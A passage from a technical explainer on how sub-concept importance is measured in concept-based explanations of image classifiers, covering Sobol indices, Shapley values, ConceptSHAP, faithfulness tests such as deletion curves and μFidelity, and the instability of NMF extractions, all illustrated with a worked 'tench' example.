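The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, after fixing every multiplier except the one for sub-concept *i*. If the output varies a lot when only the torso's multiplier changes, the torso gets a high index. Fel and colleagues choose the multipliers from a sequence that covers the possible combinations more evenly than ordinary random numbers, so they need fewer repetitions.

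At the penultimate layer, the index has an exact formula and no sampling is necessary. Let cᵢ be the contribution of sub-concept *i*. With random multipliers, the logit is M₁c₁ + … + Mₖcₖ plus a constant. The multipliers are independent and each has a variance of 1/12, so the variance of the logit is (c₁² + … + cₖ²)/12. With everything except Mᵢ fixed, the variance is cᵢ²/12. The index is therefore

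Sᵢᵀ = cᵢ² / (c₁² + … + cₖ²)

In photograph A, the squares for the torso, head and face are 36, 4 and 0, which gives indices of 90%, 10% and 0%. In photograph B, the squares are 9, 4 and 4, which gives 53%, 24% and 24%. The averages over the two photographs are 71% for the torso, 17% for the head and 12% for the face. The torso's average index exceeds its logit share of 60% because squaring increases the largest contribution's share.

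Squaring also removes the sign. A sub-concept that subtracts 3 logits gets the same index as one that adds 3, since the output varies equally in both cases. A researcher who publishes only Sobol indices could therefore present a sub-concept that counts against tench as a main reason for the answer "tench". This problem occurs at every layer, because a variance is never negative.

The index also doesn't depend on the constant or the residual, because the random multipliers don't change them. So the indices in the example would still add up to 100% even if the three sub-concepts accounted for only half of the logit.

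#### Why the indices can add up to more than 100%

At earlier layers, the network can combine sub-concepts in ways that a sum cannot express. Suppose the torso and head raise the output only in combination, so the output is proportional to the product of their multipliers, M₁M₂. The variance of this product is 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144. The torso and head each account for 3/144 alone, and the remaining 1/144 comes from their interaction.

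These parts add up to 100%. The *total* index of the torso includes both its own part and the interaction, which makes 4/7, or 57%. The head's total index is also 57%, and the two add up to 114% because both include the interaction. An interaction of three sub-concepts would count three times.

It would therefore be wrong to attribute 57% of the output to the torso and 43% to everything else. Dividing the indices by their sum would give 50% each but hide the interaction. It's better to publish the original indices along with their sum, because readers can infer from a sum well above 100% that the sub-concepts interact.

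### Shapley values

When sub-concepts interact, the effect of removing one depends on which others are still present. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a reward among cooperating players, deals with this by averaging over every possibility. To calculate it, a researcher adds the sub-concepts one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how much the payoff rises when each one joins. The average rise is the sub-concept's Shapley value:

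φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ η(S with i) − η(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of sub-concepts that doesn't include *i*. The number of sub-concepts is *m*, and η(S) is the payoff from S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*.

If the payoff is the tench logit at the penultimate layer, the torso adds 6 to photograph A no matter which sub-concepts were added before it, so its Shapley value is also 6. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, proves that occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same result for linear models without a constant term. Adding a constant doesn't change the Shapley values, because it cancels when one payoff is subtracted from another.

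This agreement ends as soon as there is a non-linear step between the sub-concepts and the output. Suppose that, at an earlier layer, the torso could add 6 and the head 2, but a later layer caps the output at 6:

| Measure | Torso | Head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 1 | 6 |

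Gradient × input gives zero for both because the output is already at the cap, where a small change in either coefficient has no effect. Occlusion gives the head zero because the torso alone reaches the cap. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both distribute the full 6, but in different proportions. Integrated gradients increases both sub-concepts together from zero, and they reach the cap three quarters of the way along the path, so each gets three quarters of what it would have added without the cap. The torso's Shapley value is 5, the average of the 6 it adds if it comes first and the 4 it adds if it comes second.

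Each of these four answers is correct for a different question, and nothing in the network determines which one to use. CRAFT's finer concepts come from earlier layers, so their weights always depend on such a choice, while the weights of sub-concepts at the penultimate layer do not.

#### ConceptSHAP

At the penultimate layer, the only reason to calculate Shapley values is to divide up something other than the logit. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, divide up accuracy. Their method, ConceptSHAP, uses a payoff called the completeness score:

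η(S) = (best accuracy from the concepts in S − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full network − accuracy of guessing)

Finding the best accuracy starts with measuring how close each part of an image is to each concept's direction. A small network is then trained to rebuild the activation from these measurements alone, and the rebuilt activation is passed through the remaining layers of the original network. A score of 1 means the concepts preserve everything the network needs to be as accurate as before, and 0 means they are no better than guessing.

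A simplified version of this payoff shows how different the weights can be. Suppose the network labels a photograph "tench" when the tench logit is above 4, and the payoff is the share of the two photographs that it recognises. With the torso alone, the logits are 6 and 3, so it recognises only photograph A. Adding the head or the face lets it recognise both, and without the torso it recognises neither. The Shapley values are 83% for the torso and 8% each for the head and the face. The head adds twice as much to the logit as the face, but they get equal credit because either one can lift photograph B over the threshold once the torso is present.

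Yeh and colleagues found a real case of the same divergence in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They extracted four concepts from it. Adding phrases typical of one concept, outright condemnation such as "wasting my time", to reviews lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases from a second, more mildly negative concept lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP value, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps to identify weakly negative reviews that the other concept misses. If that's right, the milder concept is more important for accuracy while the harsher one has a larger effect on the output, so calling either one "more important" is ambiguous unless the report says which sense it means.

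ConceptSHAP can also detect concepts that work only in combination. Yeh and colleagues describe an idealised model whose answer depends on whether an odd or an even number of concepts is present. If the set is missing any of these concepts, the best possible prediction is a guess, so the completeness score is zero. ConceptSHAP therefore gives each concept equal credit for the full set's score. A TCAV score might miss these concepts, because TCAV relies on each concept having a roughly linear effect of its own.

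The Shapley formula is the only one with all four of these properties: the values add up to the payoff of the full set, interchangeable concepts get equal values, a concept that never changes the payoff gets zero, and the values for a weighted sum of payoffs are the same weighted sum of the values for each payoff. These properties are guaranteed only if the values are calculated accurately. The four values for the film reviews add up to 0.90, but Yeh and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.97 for the same concepts. Estimation error, or a score above zero for the empty set, could account for the gap.

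ConceptSHAP also has a version for individual classes, which calculates accuracy over the images whose *true* label is the class, whereas LENS uses the images that the network *assigns* to the class. A sub-concept that makes the network mistake carp for tench adds to the tench logit share, but this does not increase the network's accuracy on photographs of tench.

The exact calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of concepts grows, because it uses every set they can form. In an experiment with photographs of 50 animal species, Yeh and colleagues kept 53 concepts, which can form about nine quadrillion sets. Even CRAFT's 25 sub-concepts would require 34 million sets. In practice, ConceptSHAP values for a large number of concepts have to be estimated from a sample of these sets.

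#### Shapley values from neighbouring segments

*Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) reduces the computation by limiting which players can interact. Its method, CONE-SHAP, uses groups of similar image segments as concepts, as ACE does. The players are the segments of one photograph instead of directions in activation space, and the payoff is how much the class logit falls when segments are removed.

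Li and colleagues divide each photograph into segments at three sizes, which can produce more than a hundred segments. To avoid testing every combination, they assume that a segment interacts only with its neighbours, meaning the segments that touch it or belong to the same concept. They choose five neighbours at random and calculate the Shapley value within that group, which takes a few dozen combinations at most. They settled on five neighbours and a single random sample after a test on five ImageNet classes. The test measured how accuracy changed when they added or removed the top concepts, so it supports the ranking but doesn't show how close the estimates are to exact Shapley values.

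CONE-SHAP computes a concept's weight for the whole class by averaging the values of all the segments that belong to it. The weight therefore describes a typical segment of the concept and isn't reduced if the concept is rare. Suppose that in the tench example each sub-concept fills one segment wherever it appears, and that the segment's value equals the sub-concept's contribution. The torso then has an average of 4.5, and the head and face each have an average of 2, because photograph A has no face segment to lower the face's average. By logit share, the head is worth twice as much as the face, because a logit share also reflects how often a concept occurs.

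### From single photographs to a whole class

TCAV and ConceptSHAP produce a number for the class directly. The other measures produce one number per photograph, and the researcher has to decide how to combine them. This decision can change the weights as much as the choice of measure does:

| Class weight | Torso | Head | Angler's face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed contributions divided by summed logits (logit share) | 60% | 27% | 13% |
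| Average of each photograph's shares | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| Average derivative, as a share of the total | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| TCAV score | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of each photograph's Sobol indices | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| Sobol indices of the average contributions | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Shapley values for the simplified accuracy payoff | 83% | 8% | 8% |

The first two rows are nearly identical only because the logits of the two photographs, 8 and 7, are nearly equal.

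The order of the steps matters more for the Sobol index. If the researcher calculates an index for each photograph and then averages the indices, the torso gets 71% and the face 12%. If they first average the contributions, which gives 4.5, 2 and 1, and then calculate a single index from those averages, the torso gets 80% and the face 4%. A phrase like "the Sobol importance of the torso" could refer to either result.

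The torso ranks first here under every measure that can rank the sub-concepts, but its weight ranges from 50% to 83% depending on the measure. So two studies could report very different percentages for the same sub-concept of the same network without either making a mistake.

### Negative contributions and the missing remainder

Even with NMF, a sub-concept can lower the logit, because the class weights in the network's last step can be negative. Suppose the extraction finds a fourth sub-concept, water, which lowers the logit by 1 for each unit of its coefficient. Its coefficient is 1 in photograph A and 2 in photograph B, so it contributes −3 in total and reduces the summed logit from 15 to 12.

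| | Torso | Head | Angler's face | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed contribution | 9 | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| Share of the net logit (12) | 75% | 33% | 17% | −25% |
| Share of the sum of absolute values (18) | 50% | 22% | 11% | 17% |
| Average total Sobol index | 65% | 14% | 10% | 11% |

The torso still contributes 9 logits. Its share of the net logit rose from 60% to 75% only because water's negative contribution reduced the total. Taken literally, the LENS definition (a share of the summed logits) matches this version. The shares add up to 100%, but the positive ones alone add up to 125%, so a pie chart can't show them. The shares also become unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If water contributed −14, the net logit would be 1 and the torso's share would be 900%.

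Dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids such extremes, because no share can exceed 100%. The torso's share becomes 50%. But this method drops the signs unless the researcher reports them separately, and it moves water ahead of the face in the ranking. Water also ranks third by Sobol index, which doesn't show that water counts against tench.

With NMF at the penultimate layer, a sub-concept's contributions have the same sign in every photograph because its coefficient is never negative and the derivative is constant. PCA coefficients can be negative, so a direction can raise the logit by 5 in one photograph and lower it by 5 in another. Its contributions then sum to zero, although it strongly affects both logits.

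The total can also include or exclude the constant and the residual. Both are zero in the example, but in a real network the sub-concepts rarely account for the whole logit. If the constant and the residual together added 2.5 logits to each photograph in the version without water, the summed logit would be 20 instead of 15. The torso would then account for 45% of the actual logit, or 60% of the part that the sub-concepts explain. Reporting only the 60% would leave out that a quarter of the logit comes from the constant and the residual.

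The weights also depend on the choice of baseline. Subtracting zero compares the photograph with one in which the sub-concept is absent. A researcher who wants to know what distinguishes tench from other fish might instead use the average fish photograph as the baseline. If that photograph had a torso coefficient of 1 and head and face coefficients of 0, the torso would contribute only 3 logits beyond the baseline, compared with 4 for the head and 2 for the face. The head would then have the largest weight, 44%, and the torso would have 33%. The torso still contributes a lot to the tench score, but most of that contribution would also be present in the average fish photograph.

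Serre's 60% for the torso is hard to interpret, even if it is a logit share, because he didn't say whether any sub-concepts had negative contributions or whether the total included the constant and the residual.

### Which measure to report

For sub-concepts at the penultimate layer, the contribution in logits is the best basis for a ranking. It is exact, keeps its sign, requires no random sampling and doesn't depend on the length of the directions. Contributions can also be added correctly, for example to combine "torso" and "head" into "fish". Researchers should publish the average contribution in logits next to any percentage, because it stays the same whichever total they divide by and lets readers calculate the other shares.

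At earlier layers, a sub-concept has no single correct contribution. Integrated gradients and Shapley values of the logit at least add up to the change in output from the baseline. Total Sobol indices are a reasonable way to find which sub-concepts the output is sensitive to, including through interactions, but another measure, such as occlusion, is needed to show whether each sub-concept raises or lowers the output. ConceptSHAP is suited to finding whether a set of concepts is sufficient for the network to classify correctly and which of them could be left out.

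Whatever the measure, a weight is only reproducible if the researcher also states:

- the layer, the extraction method and the number of sub-concepts
- how many images the calculation covers, and whether they are the images that people labelled as the class or the ones that the network assigned to it
- the output in question (logit, probability or accuracy), and the baseline
- how the weight combines the values from individual images
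- what the percentages are percentages of, including the treatment of negative contributions, the constant and the residual
- for estimates from random samples, the number of samples and the variation between repeated runs

Giving the range across images also helps, because a class average can hide large differences. For the example with water, a full statement might read: "In the two photos that the network assigned to tench, the torso contributed an average of 4.5 logits, relative to a baseline of zero. This is 75% of the summed tench logit, after subtracting 3 logits for water. The torso's share was 86% in one photo and 60% in the other. The constant and the residual were zero."

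## Testing whether the weights match what the model computes

Different measures can give the same sub-concept very different weights, so researchers need to check the weights against the network itself. If the torso matters most for "tench", removing it should lower the tench score more than removing any other sub-concept. Researchers call this agreement between an explanation and the network's computation "faithfulness". They already tested heatmaps for it by removing pixels. In the Holistic paper, Fel and colleagues adapted three of these tests to remove sub-concepts instead: C-Deletion, C-Insertion and C-μFidelity.

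### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test for one photograph has five steps:

1. Rank the sub-concepts from most to least important.
2. Rebuild the activation from the coefficients, feed it into the rest of the network and record the class score.
3. Set the coefficient of the top sub-concept to zero and record the score again.
4. Continue down the ranking until every coefficient is zero.
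5. Plot the scores and calculate the area under the curve.

An insertion test starts with all coefficients at zero and restores them one at a time, the most important first. (The main text of the Holistic paper describes this order as "increasing", but the proofs in its appendix start with the most important sub-concept. Starting with the least important would make a good ranking look bad.)

Photograph A, the close-up of the fish from the earlier example, illustrates the curves. The torso contributes 6 logits, the head 2 and the angler's face 0.

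| Sub-concepts removed or added | Deletion, torso first | Deletion, face first | Insertion, torso first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| One | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Two | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Area, as a share of the full score | 25% | 75% | 75% |

A good deletion curve drops steeply at first and then flattens out, while a bad one stays high until the last few steps. A good insertion curve rises steeply and then levels off. At the penultimate layer, the curve averaged over all possible orders is a straight line with an area of 50% under it, which researchers can use as the benchmark for a random ranking.

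The area also depends on how unequal the contributions are. If ten sub-concepts contributed one logit each, every ranking would produce the same straight line, and even a perfect measure would score 50%. So if one class has a steeper curve than another, its weights aren't necessarily more accurate.

At the penultimate layer, deletion and insertion are the same test. The two torso-first curves in the table add up to 8 at every step because removing a sub-concept lowers the score by the same amount that adding it raises the score. Reporting both provides extra information only at earlier layers, where sub-concepts interact. In the earlier example, where the output is capped at 6, removing the torso lowers the score by 4, but adding the torso on its own raises it by 6.

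### The μFidelity correlation

Deletion and insertion curves depend only on the order of the sub-concepts, while μFidelity also depends on the sizes of their weights. The researcher picks a random set of sub-concepts, adds up their weights, removes them all together and records how far the score falls. After repeating this for many sets of the same size, they calculate the Pearson correlation between the sums and the drops. A correlation of 1 means that the drops increase linearly with the sums.

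Photograph A has three possible pairs of sub-concepts:

| | Torso and head | Torso and face | Head and face | Correlation with the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual drop in the logit | 8 | 6 | 2 | |
| Sum of contributions | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Sum of RISE values | 12 | 11 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Sum of derivatives | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.98 |
| Sum of total Sobol indices | 100% | 90% | 10% | 0.97 |

RISE gets a perfect correlation even though it gives the face a value of 4 in a photograph without one. Adding the same constant to every weight or changing their scale doesn't affect the correlation, so a μFidelity of 1 doesn't show that the percentages are right. Of these four measures, only the contributions pass the stricter test of comparing the sums directly with the drops.

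The derivatives also give weight to the missing face, yet they score slightly higher here than the Sobol indices. With so few sub-concepts, differences between correlations this close to 1 mean little.

### Sobol indices against TCAV scores

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues used deletion and insertion to compare their total Sobol index with the TCAV score. They tested a trained ResNet50V2 (a revised version of ResNet50) with five random seeds, using 100,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images per seed. In each run, they ranked the sub-concepts by each measure, removed or added them in that order, and recorded the logit.

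The Sobol ranking gave steeper curves in both tests. Its curves were also steeper when Fel and colleagues replaced NMF with PCA or two other ways of finding directions, so the advantage doesn't depend on NMF.

This is good evidence against ranking sub-concepts by TCAV score, but TCAV is easy to beat because at the penultimate layer it can't rank the sub-concepts that raise the logit. Almost any measure that takes size into account should do better.

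A comparison with plain contributions would be more demanding. At the penultimate layer, the Sobol index ranks sub-concepts in the same order as their contributions if no contribution is negative. If some are negative, the Sobol index can do worse. Suppose photograph A also contains water, which subtracts 1 logit. The Sobol index ranks water above the face because it ignores the sign. In the deletion test, removing water third then raises the logit from −1 to 0, whereas the ranking by contributions puts water last.

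### Eight measures at four depths

In the Holistic paper, Fel and colleagues ran a broader comparison, applying eight importance measures to sub-concepts extracted from the output of each of four successive ResNet50 blocks, using ten ImageNet classes. On average, the measures did better on all three tests in later blocks. The paper reports these results only as curves, without exact figures for the differences between measures.

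The paper gives this as a reason to work at the last layer. That is a good reason if the aim is to describe each sub-concept with a single number, since sub-concepts from earlier layers can interact before the logit is computed.

However, the trend doesn't show that the last layer's sub-concepts are better. The scores would improve towards the end of the network anyway, because there is less computation left to explain. Early sub-concepts could match parts of the fish more closely and still get a worse deletion curve, because the network later combines those parts in complicated ways.

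### Two theorems about the penultimate layer

Fel and colleagues also prove that some measures get the best possible scores when the sub-concepts come from the penultimate layer:

- **Deletion and insertion:** gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE give optimal curves. So does any other measure that ranks the sub-concepts in the order of their contributions.
- **μFidelity:** the same four measures reach a correlation of 1. So does any measure that equals *a* times the contribution plus *b*, where *a* is positive and both numbers are the same for every sub-concept.

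The proof for deletion and insertion uses matroids, structures in which always taking the best remaining item gives the best overall result. The logit is simply a sum of contributions, so removing the largest ones first leaves the lowest possible score at every step.

μFidelity gives this result because removing a set of sub-concepts lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions. If the weights are the contributions, the test correlates these sums with themselves, so the correlation is 1.

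These theorems are useful for checking software. If someone calculates contributions at the penultimate layer and gets a μFidelity of 0.9, the code has a bug. But a perfect score confirms only that part of the calculation is correct. The mistaken factor of one half in the paper's formula for integrated gradients would pass all three tests, because halving every weight changes neither their order nor the correlation.

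The theorems also hold for any set of directions, good or bad. In the earlier example, the extraction found a torso, a head and a face. Suppose another extraction replaces the torso and head with "whole fish", which is the sum of their directions, and "extra torso", which has the torso's direction. Photograph A is then one part whole fish and one part extra torso. Photograph B is one part whole fish and two parts face.

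| | Original sub-concepts | Alternative sub-concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logit shares | Torso 60%, head 27%, face 13% | Whole fish 67%, extra torso 20%, face 13% |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| μFidelity of the contributions | 1 | 1 |
| Summed logit during deletion | 15, 6, 2, 0 | 15, 5, 2, 0 |
| Area under the deletion curve | 34% | 32% |

Neither version has negative coefficients, so NMF could return either. In the first, the torso accounts for 60% of the logit. In the second, the top sub-concept is the whole fish, and a website visitor would see a different list and percentages. The second version has a slightly better deletion curve because its top sub-concept combines two of the original ones. Deletion curves can compare two rankings of the same sub-concepts, but they can't show which set of sub-concepts is right.

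### The random-weights check

The theorems hold even for a network that has learned nothing. In a ResNet50 with random parameters, the contributions at the penultimate layer would pass all three tests perfectly. Researchers therefore need a separate check that an explanation depends on what the network has learned.

As one such test, Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a network with random weights, where it mostly grouped the "chain saw" crops by colour. They borrowed the idea from Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who introduced it for heatmaps in 2018.

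The evidence that CRAFT passes consists of three sub-concepts of one class, judged by eye, and it concerns the sub-concepts more than their weights. A researcher could check the weights by randomising only the last step, which turns the 2,048 numbers into logits. The activations would stay the same, and so would the directions if the researcher kept the same photographs. Only the effect of each direction on the logit would change. If the weights then stayed almost the same, they would mainly reflect how strongly each sub-concept appears in the photographs rather than how the network uses it.

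### What the reconstruction leaves out

All of these tests run the network on the reconstruction UVᵀ instead of the real activation. They show whether the weights describe what the network does with the extracted sub-concepts, but leave out what it does with the residual. The proofs in the Holistic paper assume that there is no residual.

Real residuals can be large. The paper reports a "relative ℓ2" reconstruction error of 0.57 for NMF on a ResNet50 but gives no formula for it. The name suggests the length of the residual divided by the length of the activation, in which case the residual has 57% of the activation's length but only 32% of its squared length (0.57²). If the error is a ratio of squared lengths instead, the residual has 57% of the activation's squared length and about 75% of its length. Averaging separate ratios for each crop would change the meaning again. This number can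 be compared with another only if both use the same formula.

Under any of these definitions, it would be wrong to conclude that the sub-concepts miss 57% of the logit. The effect of the residual depends on how it lines up with the class weights. In the earlier example, a photograph had the activation (4, 0, 1) and the torso direction reconstructed it as (3.6, 0, 1.8). The residual was (0.4, 0, −0.8), about 22% of the activation's length. With a constant of zero, two different sets of class weights give very different results:

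| Class weights | Logit from the real activation | Logit from the reconstruction | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2, or 40% |

The same residual has no effect on one class's logit but accounts for 40% of the other's. For the second class, a deletion test would start from a logit of 1.8 and could still give a perfect score, although the network's actual logit is 3.

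The missing amount is the logit from the real activation minus the logit from the reconstruction. A researcher should calculate it for each photograph, because positive and negative differences can cancel out in an average. It also helps to count how many photographs the network still classifies as tench when given only the reconstruction.

### Keeping the leftover as a concept of its own

Some methods avoid the problem by including the leftover in the explanation. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) lets a concept span many directions instead of one. It takes the activation at each position in an image, before any averaging, and groups activations that can be built from one another. It then runs PCA on each group to find the group's main directions. Finally, it collects everything perpendicular to all the concepts into one more concept, the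 orthogonal complement.

Together, the concepts and the complement cover the whole activation space, so every activation splits into parts with nothing left over:

*a* = *a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ + *a*⊥

Multiplying each part by the class weights **w** and adding the constant *b* gives the logit:

*y* = *a*₁ · **w** + … + *a*ₙ · **w** + *a*⊥ · **w** + *b*

The contributions therefore add up to the logit exactly, apart from the constant. For the activation (4, 0, 1) and the class weights (1, 0, −1), the torso contributes 1.82 logits, the face 0.08 and the complement 1.10, for a total of 3. Readers can see that 37% of the logit comes from the complement, which is not a named concept.

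Unlike NMF, this method allows negative coefficients. The face's contribution here is positive (0.08) because its slightly negative coefficient is multiplied by a negative effect on the logit.

Vielhaben and colleagues fully decompose the logit for a photograph of a police van. Two concepts, which they interpret as the windows and livery, contribute most of the logit. The complement mainly covers the background and is the only part with a negative contribution.

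They also define a completeness score for each class:

η = 1 − |**w**⊥|² / |**w**|²

Here **w**⊥ is the part of the class weights that lies in the complement. A score of 1 means the concepts cover every direction the class weights use. Because the score describes the weights rather than a particular photograph, it can differ from the share of the logit that the concepts explain. In the example above, η is only 17%, but the torso and face supply 63% of that photograph's logit.

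MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts per class, with about 44 directions each, to reach a score of 50% for a ResNet50 trained with a newer procedure. PCA, with one direction per concept, needed 147 concepts. Five or ten single directions will therefore often miss much of what such a network uses, although a concept with 44 directions is harder to describe than one with a single direction.

Training made a surprising difference. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", the score was 0.89 for an ordinary ResNet50 and 0.49 for a ResNet50 with newer training. A Swin transformer, a network that processes images as patches, scored 0.84. A list of sub-concepts that works well for the older ResNet50 may leave out much more in a newer network, even one with the same architecture.

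In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) also keep the whole activation. They rotate it into perpendicular subspaces and back again, which leaves the network's output unchanged. If the attribution method divides up the full output, the subspaces' contributions add up to that output, even at a middle layer. One example splits the "basketball" logit of a VGG16 into contributions from the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

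The method searches for the subspaces that contribute most to the output, whereas NMF and PCA choose directions that reconstruct the activations well. This helps it avoid directions that don't affect the output. But a large contribution from the leading subspace is then partly a result of the search, so it shouldn't count as independent evidence that the concept is important.

Requiring the subspaces to be perpendicular may make related concepts harder to separate. When Vielhaben and colleagues tried this in their own method, nearly all of the relevance went to one broad concept, and in a picture of a golden retriever, the dog's head and fur were no longer separate. They argue that there is no reason to expect related parts of an animal to be perpendicular in a network's activations. The basketball example suggests that the problem doesn't affect every method with perpendicular subspaces.

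### Activations that no photograph produces

Setting a coefficient to zero can create an activation that never occurs in practice. In photographs of tench, a torso nearly always appears with a head, fins and wet scales, so the coefficients for these features rise and fall together. Removing only the torso direction produces a combination that may not match any photograph. Insertion starts even further from real photographs, with an activation of all zeros.

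At an earlier layer, this makes the results hard to interpret. The remaining layers were trained on ordinary activations, so they may respond unpredictably to an unusual one. The score may fall because the torso was important or because the network received an input unlike any in its training.

At the penultimate layer, only a weighted sum remains, so removing the torso's term lowers the logit by exactly the torso's contribution. Hiding the torso in a photograph of a tench could change the logit by a different amount, because it would probably also change the coefficients for the head, the fins and the background.

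The Holistic paper measures how far a reconstructed activation is from the nearest real one. It does this for complete reconstructions, so the results don't show how realistic an activation is after a sub-concept is removed. Researchers could calculate the same distance at every step of a deletion test and report it alongside the curve. If the distance jumps as soon as they remove the torso, the rest of the curve is less reliable. They could also set the removed sub-concept's coefficient to its average over other photographs instead of to zero, though this changes the baseline and therefore the meaning of the weight.

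Vielhaben and colleagues test the weights by removing concepts from the picture. They assign each region to its most active concept, delete the regions in order of importance and fill the gaps with an algorithm that continues the surrounding colours and shapes. They plot the network's accuracy against the share of pixels removed, so that concepts covering large areas don't have an unfair advantage over small ones. They leave out the insertion test, which would require filling in most of the picture from a few fragments.

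Among the methods that found more than one relevant concept, the version of MCD with freely oriented subspaces lowered accuracy fastest, ahead of ACE and a version based on k-means. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that accuracy would fall fastest of all with a single concept covering the whole object, which would add nothing to what a heatmap already shows. The test also removes everything in a region at once, so it can't separate the effect of the fish's scales from that of the fingers on top of them.

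### Tests with a known answer

All of these tests compare the weights with the network's response to an artificial change, and none of them shows whether the sub-concepts themselves are correct. To check that, researchers need cases where they already know the answer.

The synthetic benchmark FunnyBirds, from 2023, uses artificial birds with removable parts. A researcher can remove a bird's beak, leave the rest of the scene unchanged and measure how far the network's score falls. This drop can serve as a reference value for the beak's importance. If a method finds a "beak" sub-concept, the contribution it assigns to that sub-concept should roughly match the reference value. The comparison is only fair if the training data included some incomplete birds, because otherwise a bird without a beak is itself an unfamiliar input.

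Even then, the benchmark gives importances only for the parts its designers chose. A network might respond to a colour or the outline of the whole bird, and a method that correctly found such a sub-concept would have no part to compare it with. Good results on artificial birds also don't guarantee good results on photographs of tench, where the fish, the angler and the lake usually appear together.

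A simpler known-answer test needs no images. The researcher invents directions, coefficients and class weights, multiplies them to create artificial activations and adds a little noise. They then run the whole procedure on these activations and compare the sub-concepts and logit shares it returns with the ones they put in. If they put in a torso, a head and a face and the procedure returned "whole fish" and "extra torso", this test would expose the error, even though deletion, insertion and μFidelity would all give a perfect score.

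## Testing whether the ranking holds when the choices change

Deletion, insertion and μFidelity test the weights of a given set of sub-concepts. A second researcher who analyses the same network may extract a different set and end up with a different ranking. At least five choices can cause this while the network stays the same:

| Choice | Why it can change the ranking |
|---|---|
| Random seed | The search for U and V may start, and therefore end, somewhere else |
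| Photographs | Another sample contains different amounts of each sub-concept |
| Crop size | Small crops separate the head from the torso, while large crops show both together |
| Layer | Earlier layers keep some parts separate that later layers merge |
| Number of sub-concepts | A higher number can split one strong sub-concept into several weaker ones |

### Why NMF has no unique answer

NMF looks for two tables without negative numbers whose product UVᵀ is close to the activations. For any invertible matrix Q,

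UVᵀ = (UQ)(Q⁻¹Vᵀ)

so the tables UQ and Q⁻¹Vᵀ fit the activations exactly as well as U and Vᵀ do. If neither contains a negative number, they are an equally valid answer. Some choices of Q only reorder the sub-concepts or change the lengths of their directions, which leaves every contribution intact. Others change the sub-concepts themselves, as in the earlier example where "whole fish" and "extra torso" replaced the torso and the head. There, the coefficient for "extra torso" is the old torso coefficient minus the old head coefficient.

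That replacement works only because neither photograph contains more head than torso. If the class also had a photograph of a head alone, "extra torso" would need a coefficient of −1, but NMF coefficients cannot be negative. Varied photographs therefore rule out more of the alternatives than similar ones do. Small crops also help, because some show a head without a torso.

The starting point of the search is another source of variation. The CRAFT paper acknowledges in its appendix that its solutions may not be unique and that it has no formal guarantee, but it reports low variance between runs in its experiments. This appears to refer to the deletion and insertion test with five seeds, which can't establish whether the ranking is stable, because two extractions can have nearly the same deletion curve but different sub-concepts in first place.

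CRAFT's starting point may also make the runs look more alike than they should. It starts from a solution computed by a standard software library, which bases its initial guess on the activations rather than on random numbers. Runs with different seeds therefore probably start in nearly the same place. Starting from several random pairs of tables would be a harder test.

In the Holistic paper, Fel and colleagues varied the images instead, using subsets of 1,000. NMF's instability of 0.14 presumably means that matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But similar directions can have different weights. If one direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the class weights, a second direction that has a cosine of 0.9 with the first could have a cosine of anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83 with the class weights. The second direction's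 effect on the logit per unit could be much smaller or larger than the first's, so a researcher has to compare the weights between runs as well as the directions.

### How splitting the torso puts the head first

In the invented tench class, the torso has a logit share of 60%, the head 27% and the angler's face 13%. Suppose another extraction divides the torso into the flank, the belly and the back, each with a third of its contribution, while a third extraction doesn't separate the torso from the head at all:

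| Level of detail | Ranking by logit share |
|---|---|
| Coarse | Fish 87%, face 13% |
| Original | Torso 60%, head 27%, face 13% |
| Fine | Head 27%, flank 20%, belly 20%, back 20%, face 13% |

The head now ranks first in the fine version, although its contribution and the network's logits are unchanged. Each of the three rankings is correct for its own list. In all three, parts of the fish supply 87% of the logit and the face supplies 13%.

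Logit shares at least make the split easy to undo, because the three pieces still add up to 60%. Total Sobol indices don't add up this way, because they square the contributions, which gives more weight to any sub-concept the extraction leaves whole. If the researcher calculates them from the average contributions (4.5 logits for the torso, 2 for the head and 1 for the face), the undivided torso has an index of 80%. After the split, each piece contributes 1.5 logits and has an index of 19%, which makes 57% in total, and the head's index rises from 16% to 34%.

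Percentages are also hard to compare between extractions with different numbers of sub-concepts. If all contributions are positive, the average share is 10% with ten sub-concepts and 4% with 25. A share of 12% would be slightly above average in the first case and three times the average in the second.

### What changes with a different set of labelled images

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied methods whose concepts people define in advance. Most of these methods need a probe dataset, a collection of images in which people have labelled things such as beds, dogs and sky. A researcher runs the network on these images and looks for connections between the labels and the network's activations or outputs.

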